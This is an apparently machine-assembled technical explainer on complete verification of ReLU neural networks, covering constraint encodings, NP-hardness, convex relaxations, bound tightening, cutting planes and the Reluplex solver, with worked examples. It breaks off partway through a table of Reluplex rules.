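# Deciding neural network verification queries with convex relaxation and the sum of infeasibilities

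## Writing a network property as a satisfiability question

Neural network verification is the task of either proving that a trained network's output has a stated property for every input in some region or finding an input for which the property fails. Testing a million inputs without a failure shows only that the property holds for those inputs. An adversarial attack uses heuristics to search for a failing input, but one may still exist if the attack finds nothing. A verifier that finishes determines whether the property holds across the whole region, which is usually a continuum of points.

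Some notions of correctness are hard to write as a satisfiability question. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, observes that it is enormously difficult to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and that anyone who managed it would probably not need the network. People can, however, write down relations between inputs and outputs. Robustness means that small changes to an image should not change its label. Fairness means, for example, that two loan applicants who differ only in gender should get the same decision. Equivalence means that a small network should pick the same class as the large one it is going to replace.

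The usual way to check such a property is to turn it into a list of constraints and give the list to a solver. Most of the constraints are linear and easy. The hard ones come from the network's activation functions. Solvers often loosen these into linear constraints, which can allow solutions that the real network could never produce. In *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, Wu, Zeljić and colleagues (2022) proposed DeepSoI, which measures how far such a solution is from a genuine one and tries to reduce that distance to zero. Understanding DeepSoI requires knowing the constraints and the exhaustive search built around them.

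### Networks, regions and the two possible answers

A feed-forward network is a stack of layers. Each neuron after the input layer computes a value b by adding a constant, its bias, to a weighted sum of values from earlier layers. A hidden neuron then applies an activation function to b and passes on the result, a. In a ReLU (rectified linear unit) network, that function is a = max(0, b). A ReLU therefore has an active phase, where b ≥ 0 and a = b, and an inactive phase, where b ≤ 0 and a = 0. Both phases give a = 0 when b = 0. Output neurons usually skip the ReLU and output b.

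A verification query consists of a network, a region of inputs and a region of *bad* outputs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues, 2026) defines the problem as deciding whether the network maps some input in the first region to an output in the second. If it does, the answer is SAT (satisfiable) and the property fails, with that input as a counterexample. If not, the answer is UNSAT and the property holds.

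In one set of tests, on image robustness, Wu and colleagues used networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, with pixel values scaled to lie between 0 and 1. They picked a test image and a wrong label at random, and a perturbation bound ε between 0.01 and 0.15. The input region contains every image whose pixels are each within ε of the original's, which takes two linear inequalities per pixel. The bad outputs are those in which the wrong label scores at least as high as every other label, which can also be written as linear inequalities. UNSAT means that no image in the input region makes the network choose that wrong label. This result covers only one image, one wrong label and one ε, so ruling out every wrong label for the same image and ε takes nine queries.

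The second illustration comes from aviation. ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, and its developers explored replacing a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes with 45 small networks that fit in under 3 megabytes. Each network has five inputs: the distance to an intruding aircraft, the angle at which it lies, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has five outputs, one score for each possible advisory: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The lowest score wins. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, checked ten properties of these networks. One of them, φ3, is that when an intruder is directly ahead and flying towards the aircraft, "clear of conflict" never has the lowest score. Written out, the input region is:

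- distance between 1,500 and 1,800 feet
- angle to the intruder between −0.06 and 0.06 radians
- intruder's relative heading at least 3.10 radians, so almost exactly opposite
- own speed at least 980 feet per second, intruder's at least 960

The bad outputs are those in which the score for "clear of conflict" is less than or equal to each of the other four scores. For this property, Katz and colleagues got UNSAT on all 42 networks they tested. For another property, φ8, they got SAT and an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table. Engineers had already seen the same discrepancy in simulation.

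Both of these bad regions are conjunctions, meaning that several inequalities must all hold at once. Some properties instead fail if any one of several inequalities holds. Suppose the property is that "clear of conflict" *does* have the lowest score, as it should for a distant intruder. It fails if any of the other four advisories scores lower. The simplest approach is to run one query for each of those four and accept the property only if all four queries return UNSAT. Properties that compare two inputs need a different encoding. To check a version of robustness that applies to all inputs at once, Katz and colleagues put two copies of the network in one query, which doubles the number of ReLUs. They managed this only on small networks.

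### The constraint system

Let P_in be the condition on inputs and P_out the condition that the outputs ought to meet. Wu and colleagues write the query as three groups of constraints, here with cᵢ for the bias of neuron i and wᵢⱼ for the weight from neuron j to neuron i:

```
(1)  bᵢ = cᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ aⱼ      for every neuron i outside the input layer
(2)  aᵢ = max(0, bᵢ)          for every ReLU i
(3)  P_in  and  not P_out
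```

A solution assigns a number to every variable so that all three groups hold. Because of the negation in (3), any solution is a counterexample.

The list is redundant in the sense that the input values determine all the others. But a solver treats each b and each a as a separate variable, so it can consider a candidate in which b = 2 and a = 5 for the same neuron, then try to repair the inconsistency. Solvers differ largely in how they handle such inconsistencies.

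Groups (1) and (3) are linear, at least when the property is. Group (2) is the obstacle because each neuron adds an "or". In Bollig's translation into logic, each ReLU becomes the formula "(b ≤ 0 and a = 0) or (b > 0 and a = b)". The rest is linear arithmetic over the real numbers, for which decision procedures have long existed, so an algorithm can always settle the question, though how long it takes is a separate question.

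### Linear programs and the simplex method

Without group (2), the problem is a linear program. Solving a linear program means finding real numbers that satisfy a set of linear equations and inequalities and, optionally, minimize a linear function. Some algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time, meaning that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The simplex method lacks that guarantee but is fast in practice, and several of the solvers discussed later are built on it.

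Simplex keeps a current value, a lower bound and an upper bound for each variable. It keeps the equations in a table called the tableau. Each row of the tableau expresses one variable as a linear combination of others. The variables on the left-hand sides are *basic*, and all the rest are non-basic. Two operations do the work:

- An *update* changes the value of a non-basic variable and recomputes the basic variables that depend on it, so the equations stay true.
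- A *pivot* swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one by solving the row for the latter and substituting the result into the other rows.

A solver cannot change a basic variable directly. If a basic variable violates one of its bounds, the solver swaps it (a pivot) with a non-basic variable that can still move in the direction that reduces the violation, then sets it to the violated bound.

A small example shows both operations. Suppose p and q each lie between 0 and 1, s = p + q, and we require s ≥ 1.5. All three variables start at 0, so the basic variable s is too small. We pivot s with p, which gives the row p = s − q, and update s to 1.5. This raises p to 1.5, above its bound of 1. Increasing q would lower p, and q has room to increase, so we pivot p with q, which gives the row q = s − p. We then update p to 1, which makes q 0.5. Every variable is now within its bounds, so the program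 has a solution.

If the query requires s ≥ 2.5 instead, the same steps lead to q = s − p with s = 2.5, p = 1 and q = 1.5. Now q is too large, and the solver can't reduce it because s is already at its lower bound and p at its upper bound. The solver therefore returns UNSAT. The last row proves that this is correct, since every solution would need q = s − p to be at least 2.5 − 1 = 1.5.

Simplex always stops if it uses a suitable rule for choosing which variables to swap, such as the widely used Bland's rule. The example shows phase one, the search for any solution. Phase two starts from a solution and keeps pivoting to reduce a linear objective. Katz and colleagues did not need phase two in Reluplex, but DeepSoI depends on it.

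### Why the problem is hard

An activation pattern assigns a phase to every ReLU. Once the pattern is fixed, each constraint in group (2) becomes linear: b ≥ 0 and a = b for an active ReLU, b ≤ 0 and a = 0 for an inactive one. The whole query is then a single linear program. One way to decide a query is therefore to try every pattern, but n ReLUs have 2ⁿ patterns. Even the aircraft networks, which are small, have 300 ReLUs each and so about 2 × 10⁹⁰ patterns.

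Even a cleverer method probably can't avoid exponential time in general. Katz and colleagues state in an appendix that, given a ReLU network and a conjunction of linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, deciding whether any input satisfies the constraints is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short certificates that a computer can check quickly. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, and a polynomial-time algorithm for any of them would yield one for every problem in NP.

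The proof of hardness starts from 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each an "or" of three items, and each item is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The question is whether some assignment makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues build a network that evaluates the formula, with 1 for true and 0 for false:

- a negation is 1 − x
- a clause with items q1, q2, q3 is 1 − max(0, 1 − q1 − q2 − q3), which is 0 if all three items are 0 and exactly 1 otherwise
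- the output y is the sum over all clauses

The ReLU in each clause caps the result at 1 however many items are true. With m clauses, the output condition y = m therefore holds exactly when every clause is true. For example, the formula (X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3) is satisfiable because setting X1 and X2 to 1 and the others to 0 gives y = 3. Setting all four variables to 0 makes the first clause false and gives y = 2.

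The reduction must also restrict each input to 0 or 1, but network inputs are real numbers, and no conjunction of linear inequalities can impose that restriction. Katz and colleagues added a small gadget for each input, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. They claimed that only inputs within ε of 0 or 1 would pass. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, noticed that every x between 0 and 1 passes. For example, with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.2, the gadget outputs 0. This breaks the reduction, because an input of all halves makes each clause's items add up to 1.5, so every clause comes out as 1 and even a contradictory formula yields SAT. They fixed the reduction by instead requiring max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ to equal 0. This expression equals |x − ½| − ½, which is 0 only when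 x is 0 or 1.

Sälzer and Lange also repaired the proof of the other half of the theorem, that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues had used the counterexample input as the certificate, without showing that it can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead used the activation pattern, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked by solving one linear program. The difficulty therefore lies in the ReLU phases rather than the continuum of inputs, and the problem can be solved in polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs.

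The problem also stays hard under several other restrictions on the network. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, the journal version of their work, that it is NP-hard even with one hidden layer and a single output, and also when all weights and biases come from a set of three values, one negative, one positive and zero. Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025) proved in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* that deciding whether a network's output is ever positive is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even for two-layer networks. This is standard evidence against any algorithm in which the exponential part of the running time depends only on the number of inputs.

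Adding a little random noise to a network's weights does not make exact verification easy, as Soltanalian (2026) proved in *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*. This differs from simplex, which does well in practice roughly because its bad worst cases depend on exact values that noise would disrupt. The proof encodes a 3-SAT formula with four ReLUs per clause, so that the network's largest possible output is exactly one third of the largest number of clauses that any assignment can satisfy. It is NP-hard even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment fails at least a tenth of the clauses, and the gap between the largest outputs in these two cases grows in proportion to the number of clauses m. Gaussian noise with standard deviation 2⁻¹¹ on every weight and bias changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A verifier that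 was always correct and fast on average over the noise, for every starting network, would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for every problem in NP, which hardly anyone expects to exist.

All of these are worst-case results about networks designed to be hard to verify. Soltanalian states that the theorem does not imply that typical trained networks are hard. The results rule out a method that is always fast, but a method could still be fast in most cases.

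### One 0/1 variable per ReLU

A solver for mixed-integer linear programs can handle the "or" in each ReLU. These are linear programs in which some variables must take whole-number values, and commercial solvers for them are highly developed. In the encoding Sälzer and Lange describe, each ReLU gets a variable δ that is either 0 or 1 and a helper variable s, with the constraints b = a − s, a ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, a ≤ M⁺(1 − δ) and s ≤ M⁻δ. If δ = 0, then s must be 0, so a = b and the ReLU is active. If δ = 1, then a must be 0, so b = −s ≤ 0 and the ReLU is inactive. The constants M⁻ and M⁺ must be large enough that b always lies between −M⁻ and M⁺, and such constants are certain to exist only if the query bounds every input. The encoding is exact, but the δ variables still have 2ⁿ possible combinations of values. Katz and colleagues tried an equivalent encoding, with one very large constant M throughout,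 on eight simple satisfiable queries about the aircraft networks. The solver Gurobi finished three within about a second each and reached the four-hour limit on the other five. From its logs, they concluded that it was quick whenever it could avoid splitting into cases and timed out otherwise.

### The complete search loop

Most solvers built for the purpose use the same loop, often under the name branch and bound. It depends on a convex relaxation, an easier problem that admits every true solution of the query and some false ones. For ReLUs this typically means replacing a = max(0, b) with a few linear inequalities that form a triangle around it. A *spurious* solution satisfies the relaxation but violates at least one ReLU. In outline, following the version that Wu and colleagues give:

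```
function SOLVE(query):
    query ← TIGHTEN_BOUNDS(query)          # narrower valid ranges for neurons
    result, v ← SOLVE_RELAXATION(query)    # v: a value for every variable
    if result = UNSAT:
        return UNSAT
    if a = max(0, b) holds in v for every ReLU:
        return SAT
    choose a ReLU i whose phase is still open
    if SOLVE(query with bᵢ ≥ 0 and aᵢ = bᵢ) = SAT:   return SAT
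    if SOLVE(query with bᵢ ≤ 0 and aᵢ = 0) = SAT:    return SAT
    return UNSAT
```

A *split* is the choice of a ReLU and the two calls after it. Repeated splits produce a search tree with the original query at the root, and each step down the tree fixes the phase of one more ReLU.

A SAT answer is correct because the solver has checked v against the true ReLUs, so v is a real counterexample. An UNSAT answer from the relaxation is correct because every solution of the query also satisfies the relaxation, so if the relaxation has no solution, neither does the query. Bound tightening discards only values that no solution of the query takes. Splitting loses no solutions either, because every solution has bᵢ at least 0 or at most 0 and so falls in one of the two halves.

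The loop also always terminates. Each split fixes the phase of one more ReLU, so no branch of the tree can be deeper than n. Once every phase is fixed, the relaxation is the same as the exact problem, and a linear program decides it. So if v fails the check, at least one phase is still open, and the solver can split on that ReLU. A solver that answers SAT or UNSAT on every query, given enough time, is a complete verifier.

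In the worst case the tree has 2ⁿ leaves, as the theorem suggests, but in practice it can be far smaller. For the head-on property φ3, Katz and colleagues report 52,080 splits across all 42 networks, or about 1,240 per network. The maximum depth of nested splits averaged 22, out of a possible 300. Often, after the solver had split on about a tenth of the ReLUs, the tightened bounds determined the states of all the others. Their solver, Reluplex, adds a step to the loop that repairs individual ReLUs, so these figures do not isolate the effect of bounds. Still, people attempt complete verification because a search can take about a thousand splits when there are 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns.

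The outline leaves open how to tighten bounds, what to do with the relaxation, and which ReLU to split. Wu and colleagues identify these three choices as critical to performance. DeepSoI addresses the second by replacing the single call to SOLVE_RELAXATION with a search that tries to turn a spurious solution into a true one before the solver splits a ReLU.

### A network with two ReLUs

A network small enough to work by hand makes these steps easier to follow. It has one input x between −1 and 1, two hidden neurons and two outputs, y and z:

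```
b1 = x                b2 = −x
a1 = max(0, b1)       a2 = max(0, b2)
y  = a1 + a2          z  = a1 − a2
−1 ≤ x ≤ 1
```

**Query S** adds the constraint y ≥ 0.8. **Query U** adds y ≥ 0.8 and also −0.5 ≤ z ≤ 0.5.

At most one of the two ReLUs has a positive output at a time, so the network computes y = |x| and z = x. Query S is therefore SAT, with x = 0.9 as one counterexample. Query U is UNSAT because the condition on z keeps x between −0.5 and 0.5, where |x| is always below 0.8. A solver must derive both answers from the constraints alone, without being given the formula y = |x|.

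## Relaxing the ReLUs and tightening the bounds

To relax a ReLU, a solver first needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u on its input b. If l ≥ 0, the ReLU is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. Its constraint is linear in both cases. Only an *unstable* ReLU, one with l < 0 < u, needs relaxing, because both phases are still possible.

### The triangle around an unstable ReLU

Plot b on the horizontal axis and a on the vertical one. Between l and u, the true ReLU consists of a flat segment from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and a rising one from (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex shape that contains both is the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). Its sides give three linear inequalities:

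```
a ≥ 0
a ≥ b
a ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l)
```

The third side is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Ehlers (2017) introduced these inequalities for ReLUs in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, and they are usually called the Planet relaxation.

The triangle admits points where a is too large, and the worst ones lie on its top side. For b ≤ 0, a point there exceeds the true value by u(b − l)/(u − l), which grows as b rises. For b ≥ 0, the excess is u(b − l)/(u − l) − b, which simplifies to |l|(u − b)/(u + |l|) and shrinks as b rises. The largest possible violation is therefore at b = 0:

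```
u|l| / (u + |l|)
```

With l = −1 and u = 1, the maximum error is 0.5, and raising l to −0.1 reduces it to about 0.09. The maximum error is always between half the smaller of u and |l| and that smaller value itself, so tightening one bound can be enough. For example, when l = −0.01 and u = 100, the relaxation is off by at most 0.01 even though the input range is wide.

The 0/1 encoding gives the same triangle if δ can take any value between 0 and 1 and the constants are the neuron's own bounds, M⁺ = u and M⁻ = |l|. The constraints become a ≤ u(1 − δ) and a − b ≤ |l|δ, and a suitable δ exists exactly when a ≤ u(b − l)/(u − l). *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) describes the two forms as equivalent. If both constants are instead one very large M, as in the encoding Katz and colleagues tried, a relaxed ReLU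 can be wrong by M/2. This may partly explain why Gurobi did so badly on that encoding.

### Spurious solutions

The relaxed problem is now a linear program. As in the search loop above, if it is UNSAT, so is the original query, and if its solution satisfies every true ReLU constraint, the query is SAT. A solution that violates any of these constraints is spurious and leaves the query undecided.

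Both queries on the two-ReLU network have relaxations with spurious solutions. The inputs to its ReLUs are b1 = x and b2 = −x, both between −1 and 1, so the top side of each triangle is a ≤ (b + 1)/2. At x = 0 this allows a1 = a2 = 0.5, which gives y = 1 and z = 0. These values satisfy y ≥ 0.8 and −0.5 ≤ z ≤ 0.5, so the point solves the relaxations of both S and U, even though S is SAT and U is UNSAT. The real network outputs y = 0 at x = 0, and the relaxed solution is off by 0.5 at each ReLU, the most the triangle allows.

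For query S, no tighter convex relaxation would remove this spurious solution. The inputs x = 1 and x = −1 are both true counterexamples, with (a1, a2) equal to (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the spurious solution is exactly halfway between them. A convex set that contains two points also contains the line segment between them, so any convex relaxation that includes both counterexamples must include the spurious solution too. A solver that finds the spurious solution has to split into cases or search for a better solution. Query U has no true solutions, so a tight enough relaxation can prove that it has none.

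### Computing the bounds

Interval arithmetic takes the least computation. It computes the lower bound of a weighted sum from the lower bound of each variable with a positive weight and the upper bound of each variable with a negative weight, and does the reverse for the upper bound. In the example, a1 and a2 each lie between 0 and 1, so interval arithmetic bounds y = a1 + a2 between 0 and 2, but y never exceeds 1. The bound is loose because interval arithmetic treats a1 and a2 as independent, although both depend on x and are never large together.

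Linear bound propagation keeps track of such dependencies by bounding each neuron with linear functions of earlier neurons. DeepPoly and CROWN, two widely used versions, put one line above each unstable ReLU and one below it. The upper line is the top side of the triangle. The lower line is a ≥ αb, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. To bound some neuron from above, the solver writes it as a weighted sum of ReLU outputs and replaces each output with its upper line if the weight is positive, or its lower line if the weight is negative. It then rewrites every b in terms of the previous layer and repeats until only the network's inputs remain. In the example, one round suffices:

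```
y = a1 + a2  ≤  (x + 1)/2 + (−x + 1)/2  =  1
z = a1 − a2  ≤  (x + 1)/2 − α(−x)       =  (x + 1)/2 + αx
```

In the first line x cancels, and the bound of 1 is exact. In the second, the largest value is at x = 1 and equals 1 + α, so α = 0 gives the exact bound of 1, while α = 1 gives 2, which is worse than interval arithmetic. Some earlier methods, such as Fast-Lin and DeepZ, always gave the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which here means α = 0.5 and a bound of 1.5. CROWN picks α for each neuron by a rule, and its successor α-CROWN optimises all the α's as parameters. Any α between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the solver can stop optimising at any time.

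In a deep network, the lines for each layer depend on that layer's l and u, so the solver has to run the substitution for every neuron in one layer before it can relax the next. This takes a lot of computation, but most of it is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors do quickly.

Solving a linear program for each bound gives tighter results because it can use both lower sides of every triangle at once. Ehlers did this by minimising and maximising each neuron's value in turn. He also included the negated property among the constraints, so the bounds need only hold for inputs that might be counterexamples. He could then repeat the process with the new bounds.

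For query U, two rounds of this are enough. The relaxation requires a1 ≥ x and a2 ≤ (1 − x)/2, and the query requires a1 − a2 ≤ 0.5. Therefore x − (1 − x)/2 ≤ 0.5, which gives x ≤ 2/3, and by symmetry x ≥ −2/3. With l = −2/3 and u = 2/3, the top side of each triangle drops to a ≤ (b + 2/3)/2. Adding the two upper bounds gives y ≤ 2/3, but the query requires y ≥ 0.8, so the relaxation is UNSAT and the solver finishes without splitting. On query S, the same procedure cannot tighten the bounds on x, because x = 1 and x = −1 are both real counterexamples and any valid bounds must include them.

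A solver that skips this step and keeps the bounds at −1 and 1 has to split U, but only once. Suppose it makes the first ReLU active, so x ≥ 0. Then b2 = −x is at most 0, which makes the second ReLU inactive without another split. Now y = z = x, which cannot be both at least 0.8 and at most 0.5. The other half fails in the same way with the signs reversed. In a larger network, one split can narrow the bounds of many later neurons and fix several phases at once, as happened on the aircraft networks.

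Linear programs become too slow on large networks. Zhou and colleagues report that the commercial solver CPLEX could not finish even the first relaxation within 200 seconds on image classifiers with roughly 5 to 30 million parameters. (Simplex can also produce bounds as a by-product, from the rows of its tableau.)

### The convex relaxation barrier

The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU as a function of its own b. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) proved that this limits a family of verifiers that relax each activation function separately, whether they propagate linear bounds or solve a dual problem. None of them can do better than the barrier, which is the optimum of the linear program built from the triangles with the best bounds such programs can supply.

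The barrier might not matter if the relaxation's optimum were close to the exact answer, so Salman and colleagues computed that optimum by solving a linear program for every neuron's bounds. The experiments ran on a cluster of 1,000 machines and took more than 22 years of processor time. One of their measures was robust error, the share of test images for which some image within ε gets the wrong label. A verifier can put an upper limit on this share, and tighter bounds give a lower limit. The table gives results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact figures come from a mixed-integer solver with an hour per query, and are given as ranges where it ran out of time.

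| Training | ε | Exact robust error | Best limit from triangles | Limit from a fast method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On adversarial examples | 0.03 | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
| On adversarial examples | 0.1 | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| To suit the relaxation | 0.1 | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

In the first two rows, the extra computation closes less than half of the gap between the fast method's result and the true value. The third network is different because its training procedure penalised loose bounds. The barrier may therefore hardly matter to someone who can choose how to train the network, but it can be severe for someone who has to verify a network as it is.

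Salman and colleagues also measured the largest ε each method could certify, though on only ten images per dataset. On MNIST networks with normal or adversarial training, the certified ε was 1.5 to 5 times smaller than the smallest ε at which an attack succeeded.

They list three sources of looseness. Every unstable ReLU adds some error, and errors in early layers widen the bounds in later ones. The third source is that l and u bound each neuron in a layer separately, so the relaxation must cover combinations of values that the layer can never produce. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, show that for α-CROWN this third source accounts for all the loss at each layer. Once the box of bounds is given, the best α adds no further loss.

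The loss is worst when the input region is a ball, which limits the total Euclidean size of the change rather than the change to each pixel. If a ball in a layer of 100 neurons has radius 1, the corners of the box around it are at distance 10 from its center. Chiu and colleagues instead carry forward the actual linear image of the previous layer's region. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, this raised verified accuracy (the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust) by 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier methods. Those results are for balls, so they don't show how much the method would help with the per-pixel queries that most solvers compete on.

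*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the barrier while still handling one neuron at a time. It relaxes each ReLU together with the weighted sum that feeds it. The resulting relaxation is over all of the neuron's inputs and can be tighter than the triangle over b alone. Most other attempts to pass the barrier consider several neurons at once.

### Constraints over several neurons

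In the two-ReLU network, a1 − a2 always equals x. The triangles do not imply this, since at x = 0.5 they allow a1 = 0.75 and a2 = 0, a difference of 0.75. If a solver adds the equation a1 − a2 = x to query U, the condition on z, which equals a1 − a2, immediately limits x to between −0.5 and 0.5. The triangles alone allowed x to reach 2/3. With the new bounds, y is at most 0.5, which is its true maximum.

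Finding such constraints automatically requires computing, or at least approximating, the convex hull of the joint input and output values of a group of ReLUs. k-ReLU does this for groups of k neurons. *PRIMA* (Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues, 2021) approximates the hull faster and verifies robustness for up to 14% more images than earlier work on ReLU networks. These methods produce constraints throughout the network and need more computation as it grows.

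In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) proposed using only a few. They built the method into Marabou, the solver that also hosts DeepSoI. It works in rounds:

1. DeepPoly computes ordinary bounds. If they already rule out a counterexample, the answer is UNSAT.
2. A score adapted from a branching heuristic picks two or three unstable neurons from one layer. The idea is that a neuron worth splitting is probably one whose relaxation is too loose.
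3. The solver forms sums and differences of the chosen neurons' relaxation errors and computes a limit for each. Two neurons give 4 combinations and three give 20, for each of the two lines that bound a neuron.
4. To sharpen a limit, the solver recomputes it for every combination of the neurons' phases and keeps the loosest result, which is valid whichever combination occurs.
5. Linear programs use the new constraints to tighten all the bounds.

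Shmuel and Katz illustrate this on a small network whose output is never negative. DeepPoly alone bounds the output between −0.15 and 40.1, so it narrowly fails to prove the property. Adding eight constraints on two neurons tightens the bounds to 0.1 and 26.1, so the query is UNSAT.

Three versions of Marabou ran on 344 robustness queries about MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. The standard version, with DeepPoly, solved 202, in an average of 751 seconds each. The partial method solved 301, in an average of 619 seconds. A version that generated constraints for nearly all neurons solved only 94, in an average of 4,622 seconds, because computing the constraints took too long.

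The gain is less general than it appears from the totals. Of the 99 extra queries, 65 came from one network with eight layers of 100 neurons. None of the six networks used ReLUs alone. Most used leaky ReLUs, which have a small slope instead of zero in the inactive phase. On the one network that combined ReLUs with other piecewise-linear functions, the partial method and standard Marabou each solved 18 of 36 queries. On another network, the more computationally intensive version did best, solving all 36 queries while the partial method solved 29. Shmuel and Katz have not yet compared their method with PRIMA or k-ReLU.

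### Cutting planes from refuted branches

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear inequality that removes spurious solutions but no true ones. Mixed-integer solvers have long generated cuts, and the verifier GCP-CROWN uses them in bound propagation. But this works only if the mixed-integer solver can handle the network. BICCOS, the method of Zhou and colleagues, instead gets its cuts from the verifier's own search.

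Give each ReLU an indicator t that is 1 if the ReLU is active and 0 if it is inactive. In the relaxation, t can take any value in between. Suppose the search has proved UNSAT for the subproblem in which ReLUs 1 and 3 are both inactive. Every solution of the query must then have at least one of them active, so t1 + t3 ≥ 1 holds everywhere. In general, if a refuted subproblem has k ReLUs fixed active and some others fixed inactive, the cut is:

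```
(sum of t over the active ones) − (sum of t over the inactive ones)  ≤  k − 1
```

As it stands, this cut is useless in the tree that produced it. Suppose the solver split on ReLU 1 first. In the branch where ReLU 1 is active, t1 = 1 and the cut holds automatically. In the other branch, the cut requires ReLU 3 to be active, but the solver has already split on ReLU 3 there and discarded the inactive case.

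BICCOS has two remedies. First, it shortens the cut by dropping the splits that improved the bound least and checking whether the rest still suffice for UNSAT. If fixing ReLU 3 as inactive is enough, the cut becomes t3 ≥ 1, which fixes ReLU 3 as active in the whole problem, including branches where the solver has not split on it. Second, it grows several shallow trees with different splits before the main search, since cuts from one tree can be useful in the others. The main search is also breadth-first, because subproblems near the root have fewer fixed ReLUs and yield shorter cuts.

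Zhou and colleagues compared BICCOS with β-CROWN, a search built on α-CROWN's bounds, and with GCP-CROWN. The first two rows below show the number of properties proved on large image classifiers, and the third shows the verified accuracy on a smaller CIFAR-10 network. The last column is an upper limit on what any verifier could achieve.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
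| CIFAR-100 networks | 119 | 119 | 125 | 168 |
| TinyImageNet networks | 135 | 134 | 140 | 157 |
| CIFAR-10 network | 47.5% | 49.0% | 54.5% | 65.0% |

The gains are steady, but many queries remain undecided. The change in the size of the search varies much more. On one CIFAR-10 network, the average number of subproblems fell from about 63,800 with β-CROWN to 9,900 with BICCOS, but on another it rose from about 1,600 to 10,100. BICCOS also verified more images on the second network, so its average may include harder queries that β-CROWN did not finish.

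*Clip-and-Verify* (2025), a later addition to the same family of tools, reuses linear constraints that bound propagation already produces. It uses them to remove parts of the input region that are already verified or irrelevant to a subproblem, and to tighten the bounds inside the network. Like BICCOS, it can do this on a graphics processor without an external solver.

### Tighter nodes or more of them

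Anyone setting up a complete verifier has to decide how much time to spend on each node of the search tree. Tighter bounds refute more subproblems early but take longer to compute, so the solver visits fewer nodes in the same time. A full tree doubles in size with every level, so a method that takes 100 times as long per node still saves time if it makes the tree 7 levels shallower, since 2⁷ = 128. But it may not shrink the tree that much, and on an easy query the extra time is wasted.

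Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound*, argue that the value of tighter bounds depends on the network. When few ReLUs are unstable, each split simplifies the problem a lot and quickly computed bounds do well, but when many are unstable, a single split changes little and tighter bounds help more. Their verifier, MN-BaB, enforces PRIMA's constraints at every node, using a fast approximate optimiser instead of a linear program. It improved certified accuracy by as much as 28% on harder networks, but on the largest of their three residual networks it verified only 23 of the first 100 test images, when at most 70 could have been verified.

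The evidence favours doing heavy computation where many nodes share the benefit. Shmuel and Katz use their constraints only for the first tightening, before any split, because every later node inherits those bounds and repeating the work at each node would take too long. A BICCOS cut is likewise valid in every subproblem. BICCOS adds about 2 to 10 seconds for the preliminary trees and 3 to 20 seconds for shortening cuts on hard queries. That is acceptable with a time limit of a few minutes, but a user with thousands of easy queries would do better to try plain bound propagation first.

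DeepSoI solves linear programs at each node, usually after a fast bound-tightening pass, because it needs the value they return for every b and a. Those values show which ReLUs the solution violates and by how much. Bound propagation can also show that a subproblem is UNSAT, but when it fails it yields only a bound and an input to try. Wu and colleagues use the Planet relaxation but note that any sound convex relaxation works if the solver has a procedure for it, so their method can be combined with tighter bounds and extra constraints.

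## Repairing violated ReLUs one at a time: Reluplex

A relaxed solution gives a value for every b and every a. If a ReLU's values violate a = max(0, b), a solver can change one of them to satisfy the equation, then repair any other constraints the change violates. Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) does this inside the simplex method. Ordinary simplex allows variables to be temporarily outside their bounds and corrects them one by one. Reluplex handles violated ReLUs the same way, and splits a ReLU into its two phases only when repeated corrections fail.

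The alternative at the time was to write each ReLU as an "or" and have a general-purpose solver go through the cases. Earlier tools built for neural networks could handle only very small ones, such as networks with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 neurons.

### The rules

Reluplex keeps simplex's tableau, bounds and current values, and adds a list of the pairs (b, a) that a ReLU connects. Pivots, updates and the failure rule work as before. If a basic variable is outside its bounds and no non-basic variable can move it back, the current case is UNSAT. Five rules deal with ReLUs. In their names, b stands for "backward-facing", the value computed from the previous layer, and f stands for "forward-facing", the value passed to the next layer, which this report calls a.

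| Rule | When it applies | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Update_b | b is non-basic, a ≠ max(0, b) and a ≥ 0 | Sets b to a |
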